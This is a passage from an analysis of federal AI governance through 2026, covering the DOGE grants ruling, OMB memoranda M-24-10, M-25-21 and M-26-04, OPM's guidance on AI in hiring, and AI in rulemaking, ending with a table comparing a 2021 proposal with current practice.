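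In May 2026, the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York ruled in *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* (2026), a case in which officials had relied heavily on a chatbot. Ascher (2026) recounts in *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI* that two staff members of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) gave ChatGPT descriptions of hundreds of humanities grants and asked whether each related "at all to DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). ChatGPT flagged a documentary about the Colfax Massacre because the event had affected Black civil rights. DOGE used the chatbot's answers as grounds for ending more than 1,400 grants, which were worth over $100 million according to the Free Speech Center, which follows First Amendment cases.

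The government argued that ChatGPT had only provided context. Judge Colleen McMahon replied that DOGE had chosen the tool and written the question, so the classifications were "the Government's own for constitutional purposes". She found that the cancellations violated the First Amendment and equal protection, and permanently barred the government from enforcing them. Her ruling went well beyond the remand for a fuller record that Gavoor had predicted. She also had more evidence than the record rule usually allows, including testimony from a DOGE member.

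Ascher concludes that agencies should use language models only where accountable officials can properly check the output, and should train staff on the models' weaknesses. OSTP and OIRA could turn this advice into common rules. But a review of ChatGPT before the grants project began would not have prevented the discrimination, because much of it came from the staff's prompt. Reviewers would have needed to see that prompt and a sample of the answers.

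The case also counts against relying on the White House, since President Trump had set up DOGE within the Executive Office of the President, which also houses OSTP and OMB. Gavoor and Teperdjian trust career employees with long experience, and could reply that OIRA review would prevent DOGE's methods. But career staff would find it harder than a judge would to block a project the President wanted.

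## White House oversight of agency AI from 2021 to 2026

After 2021 the White House set common rules for agencies' AI, as Gavoor and Teperdjian had wanted, but left most of the checking to the agencies. OMB wrote the rules, and OSTP has a seat on a coordinating council. The main memorandum in force in December 2026 gives OIRA no role in reviewing AI systems. It does not cite the 2021 essay, so any similarity between the two is not evidence of influence.

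### Biden's order and OMB's first safeguards

Executive Order 14,110, which President Joe Biden signed on October 30, 2023, required OMB to set minimum safeguards for government AI that affects people's rights or safety. OMB finalized them in March 2024 in memorandum M-24-10. In *The White House*, the think tank Center for American Progress counts 28 purposes for which OMB presumed that AI affected rights or safety. For such uses, agencies had to test a system in real conditions, assess its impact, obtain an independent evaluation and keep monitoring it. They also had to reduce algorithmic bias, consult affected groups and let people opt out where practicable.

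OMB thus settled which systems deserve scrutiny, a question the essay had left open. But it assigned that scrutiny to officials inside the agencies. Each agency was to have a chief AI officer, supported in larger agencies by a governance board of senior staff.

Stanford RegLab (2023) supported these posts but cautioned that the officers would need "resources, authority, and people in addition to the title". Two leaders of the 2020 ACUS study signed its letter on the draft. RegLab also thought the draft covered too much. Read literally, it might have required the Postal Service to let people opt out of the software that has read handwritten digits on mail since 1965.

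RegLab wanted OMB to allow a tool with some bias if the existing process was worse. It noted that 44% of human decisions on eligibility for food aid contained errors. An agency needs data on both processes to compare them. RegLab described a randomized test at the Labor Department of how claims examiners worked with an AI system. The test was close to the benchmarking that Gavoor and Teperdjian called essential, but it was one department's project with a university.

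Agencies also often lack the demographic data they need to measure bias. RegLab asked OMB to involve OIRA in addressing this problem because OIRA administers the Paperwork Reduction Act, which can slow down agencies that want to collect information from the public. Gavoor and Teperdjian wanted OIRA to police bias, but its administration of the Act could also make bias harder to measure.

The Center for American Progress proposed expanding OIRA's role in a different way. Agencies would have told OIRA how each significant draft rule might affect AI development and how regulated companies' use of AI might affect the rule. The review would not have covered the agencies' own AI tools.

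### A new president and a replacement memorandum

President Trump replaced Biden's order in early 2025, as GovCIO Media reported in *White House Releases New Memos on AI Acquisition, Innovation*. In February he issued Executive Order 14,215, which extended OIRA's review to the significant rules of independent agencies such as the SEC. The Office of Legal Counsel had approved that step in 2019. The White House lists interim OMB guidance, dated April 17, 2025, on the order. Because OIRA's review of these agencies covers only rules, the SEC's fraud-prediction model stayed outside it.

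On April 3, 2025, OMB replaced M-24-10 with *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), known as M-25-21. The new memorandum kept much of the earlier structure, including the chief AI officers, the governance boards and the annual inventories, partly because of laws Congress had passed. The AI in Government Act of 2020 required OMB to issue a memorandum of this kind, and a law of December 2022 required the inventories. Gavoor and Teperdjian had not wanted to wait for legislation, but a new president could drop an executive order more easily than the parts of the system required by statute.

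Under M-25-21, AI is "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for a decision or action that significantly affects matters such as civil rights, safety or access to government services. OMB presumes that 15 categories of use are high-impact, including decisions on benefits, police risk assessments of individuals and the screening of job applicants. The list is shorter than Biden's partly because its categories are broad, but Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* notes that some uses were dropped, such as those involving election infrastructure.

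Before using a high-impact system, an agency must test it and write an impact assessment. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system must review the assessment. The agency must then monitor the system, train the staff who use it, keep suitable human oversight, take feedback, and offer human review and appeals where appropriate. OMB gave agencies 365 days, until April 3, 2026, to document these practices or stop using the system.

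OMB dropped the separate duty to reduce algorithmic bias and the general right to opt out. Agencies now address discrimination mainly in the impact assessment, where they describe how they will limit expected harms such as "unlawful discrimination", and in later monitoring for violations of civil rights law.

### Who checks the agencies?

OMB sets the standards and can ask agencies for reports, but each agency's chief AI officer oversees compliance. The officer can waive any required practice for a particular system after finding, in writing, that the practice would increase risks overall or seriously impede critical operations. The officer must tell OMB within 30 days and recertify the waiver every year, but does not need OMB's approval. Small, temporary pilot projects are exempt if the officer certifies them.

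An agency can also decide that a use in one of the 15 categories is not high-impact. An official then explains the decision in writing to the chief AI officer, and OMB sees the explanation only if it asks. The agency publishes a summary of every such decision and every waiver, its AI inventory, and a compliance plan that it renews every two years.

M-25-21 leaves the sunk-cost problem that worried Gavoor and Teperdjian largely in place. OMB expects chief AI officers to "champion" their agencies' AI goals, and the same officers decide when the safeguards apply. The independent reviewer also works for the agency. But the officers and the reviewer can see how staff use a tool, as Haim wanted.

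Unlike Order 13,960, M-25-21 covers independent regulatory agencies. It also covers AI that agencies use in enforcement, so the SEC must consider whether its fraud-prediction model is high-impact. This is uncertain because the model only helps choose whom to examine. OMB's definition of AI excludes systems that follow only human-written rules, even if they affect many people.

Within OMB, the federal chief information officer's staff seem to lead this work. When the White House (2025) announced the April memoranda, it quoted Greg Barbaccia from that office and Lynne Parker, OSTP's principal deputy director. This is only suggestive, because M-25-21 assigns the work to OMB's director or a "designated senior official". That person chairs the Chief AI Officer Council, which coordinates agencies' use of AI and includes OSTP.

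### A different meaning of "bias"

In July 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14,319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which sets two "Unbiased AI Principles" for large language models that agencies buy. The first, truth-seeking, requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. The second, ideological neutrality, bars developers from deliberately building partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

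The neutrality principle addresses a different problem from the 2021 essay. A program that wrongly rejects more disability claims from one group than from another is biased in Gavoor and Teperdjian's sense, even if it never produces political text. The principle may instead be breached by a chatbot that volunteers partisan opinions, whether or not it affects anyone's benefits. The principle also does little about slanted instructions from officials, because the order allows slant that comes from the user, as it did in the DOGE grants case.

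OMB issued memorandum M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), to tell agencies how to apply the order. New contracts for language models must include terms on the two principles, and vendors must supply basic documents such as a summary of the model's training, risks and test results. For some uses, an agency may ask for more, including the vendor's own tests for political bias. An agency can end the contract if a vendor refuses to correct violations. Agencies check compliance themselves, mostly by reviewing documents. OMB did not create a waiver procedure or require agencies to publish what they learn. The memorandum expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

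The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, found the principles hard to turn into contract language. Will (2026) reports in *'Hallelujah'* that GSA removed the phrase "unbiased AI principles" from most of its new AI clause, which became mandatory on October 19, 2026. Contractors must still provide related documents on request and make "reasonable efforts" to prioritize accuracy and objectivity. The government may also test models for "unsolicited ideological content", a term that Corynne McSherry, legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, considered unclear.

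OMB's other 2026 memoranda do not appear to have changed the main duties. None of the titles the White House listed through late June suggests a replacement for M-25-21, and the government's personnel office still treated M-25-21 as the governing policy in August.

### What the inventories and audits reveal

The inventories have made federal AI much more visible than it was in 2020. The Department of Veterans Affairs alone listed 367 systems (Oliverio, 2026, *VA inventory report reveals 367 AI systems operating in healthcare*). The 2020 ACUS study found only 157 uses across 142 agencies, though it had to rely on web searches.

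An inventory's accuracy depends on how well the agency classifies its own AI uses. FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026) reports that the Small Business Administration's inspector general called for better classification of high-impact uses, a strategy for generative AI and an AI governance board. OMB had told large agencies to have such a board, or to give the job to an existing body, by July 2025. The inspector general pointed out the problem more than a year after that deadline. This supports Gavoor and Teperdjian's view that inspectors general can do some of an oversight board's work, but it also suggests that OMB does not always enforce its own deadlines.

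The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, has made AI a priority for 2027 to 2032. Will (2026) reports in *GAO to monitor government AI use, hire AI experts in coming years* that GAO plans to assess how agencies use and oversee AI and how well the government's AI policies work. GAO has lost many of its information technology staff.

### AI in federal hiring

In August 2026, the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets hiring policy for the civil service, showed how much the high-impact standard depends on the words "principal basis". Federal hiring took 87 days on average, against a target of 80, and OPM's *Hey Siri, Hire a Federal Employee* attributed the slow adoption of AI partly to agencies being "overly cautious" about the standard. OPM's director, Kupor (2026), advised agencies in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*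 that most common uses of AI in hiring generally fall outside the standard.

OMB presumes that AI tools used to screen job applicants are high-impact. Kupor argues that an agency can overcome this presumption if an official independently reviews the evidence and reaches a decision that it justifies, because the AI output is then no longer a principal basis for the decision. An agency that meets these conditions could use AI to summarize résumés, recommend rejecting unqualified applicants, or score and rank candidates without treating the tool as high-impact.

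Kupor's test depends on what officials do. If they approve the AI's results without checking the applications, or repeat its reasons in their own notes, the agency must treat the tool as high-impact, even if an official signs off.

The conditions for exemption are hard to meet. If 1,000 people apply for a job and an AI tool marks 50 as qualified, an official who spends ten minutes on each application needs about 167 hours, or just over four working weeks, to review them all. Reading only the 50 takes about eight hours, but the other 950 people have lost their chance because of the tool, which makes it high-impact by OPM's test. The agency would have to review every application to be exempt from the safeguards, and skipping that review is what saves the most time.

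Those safeguards, set out in M-25-21, include testing before use, an impact assessment, and monitoring for discrimination. Other duties apply regardless of how the agency classifies the tool. For example, selection methods must be validated against the job's duties, and the agency must apply veterans' preference correctly, protect applicants' data, keep auditable records, and preserve existing ways to seek reconsideration.

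A rejected applicant can use those existing procedures to challenge the rejection, but has no right under the memorandum to challenge the agency's view that the tool was not high-impact. The agency's chief AI officer can reverse that view at any time, and OMB can ask to see the reasons. OPM consulted OMB on its advice, but the advice is not an official OMB ruling.

Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, welcomed the clear instructions but objected to how they treated applicant evaluation. In FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026), he argued that a tool's summaries and recommendations could strongly affect who gets a job without the tool being subject to the safeguards. He added that several agencies had used similar reasoning in their latest inventories. The objection is serious, because a summary that leaves out an applicant's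 best experience can mislead even a conscientious official. Kupor answers that the official must also read the original documents, but without the required monitoring, an agency may not notice when officials stop doing so.

The government has also moved away from a common measure of hiring bias. In June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the 1978 guidelines behind the 80% rule were unlawful and unconstitutional because their reliance on disparate impact encouraged employers to take race into account. OPM then removed references to the guidelines from its personnel regulations. Agencies may still check their overall hiring data for adverse effects on groups, and Kupor lists this as an acceptable use of AI. But under M-25-21, agencies must guard against "unlawful" discrimination, so their duty shrinks when the government takes a narrower view of what the law forbids.

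### Staff for human review

Both OMB's safeguards and OPM's exemption depend on agencies having people to check AI output. In October 2026 Rudolf Rojas, an information technology manager and security lead at the Agriculture Department, told a conference in Washington that keeping a human in the loop was "untenable" after cuts to staff and contract support. He wanted AI agents to do the work and report back, with minimal privileges and continuous network monitoring (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*).

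Rojas was speaking for himself about information technology, not announcing the department's policy on benefits or hiring. At the same event, an adviser at Customs and Border Protection supported human involvement. Still, if Rojas is right about resources, agencies will struggle to do the kind of review OPM describes, and the same shortage would make benchmarking difficult.

### AI in rulemaking

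Agencies have also begun to use AI to write regulations, and part of the dispute in 2026 is whether outsiders can tell. The legal scholar Bridget Dooling writes in an abstract featured in Legal Theory Blog's *Dooling on Outside Helpers, Rulemaking, and the Presumption of Regularity* (2026) that agencies do not acknowledge AI's role in specific rules and that AI-written text can pass undetected. Anyone challenging a rule under the APA for improper AI use would first need to know that the agency had used AI.

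*AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* (Newhouse, 2026) connects the concern to the Trump administration's campaign to repeal regulations, since agencies may find AI-assisted decisions harder to explain and defend. SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026) reports that former federal officials have warned that courts may overturn such actions. That risk gives agencies a reason to be careful but also to withhold details of their methods.

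The evidence may not be preserved either. In its *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*, the National Archives advises that using an AI platform does not by itself create a federal record. A prompt or draft may become one if, for example, officials circulate it to colleagues or rely on it to make a decision. Even then, it may count as an "intermediary" record, which the agency can destroy after producing the next version. A court that asked for the full record of a rule might therefore receive the final text and the public comments, but not the prompts that produced the first draft.

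OIRA already reviews significant draft rules, now including those from independent agencies, so it could ask each agency whether it used AI to help write the draft and publish the answer with the other review documents. M-25-21 does not require this. Rulemaking is not among OMB's 15 presumed high-impact categories, and under OPM's reasoning, a draft that officials independently reviewed and adopted would probably not be high-impact.

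### The 2021 design and current practice

Only part of Gavoor and Teperdjian's plan is in place. The White House has issued binding rules, but agencies still make most decisions about particular systems.

| Part of the 2021 design | Status in December 2026 | Current arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory requirements for agencies' AI | Exists | OMB issues them, and they also cover independent agencies |
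| OSTP makes AI policy | Altered | OMB writes the policy; OSTP sits on the Chief AI Officer Council |
| No separate AI oversight board | Altered | Large agencies must have internal governance boards, which also promote AI |
| OIRA discloses the changes it recommends | Altered | Agencies publish inventories and summaries of waivers and high-impact decisions |
| New technical experts at OIRA and OMB | Altered | OMB encourages agencies to recruit and train their own |
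| OIRA assesses the risks of individual systems | Absent | Each agency assesses its own systems |
| Benchmarking with a random share of cases | Absent as a duty | Agencies compare a system's expected benefits with their existing process, but need not keep deciding some cases without AI |
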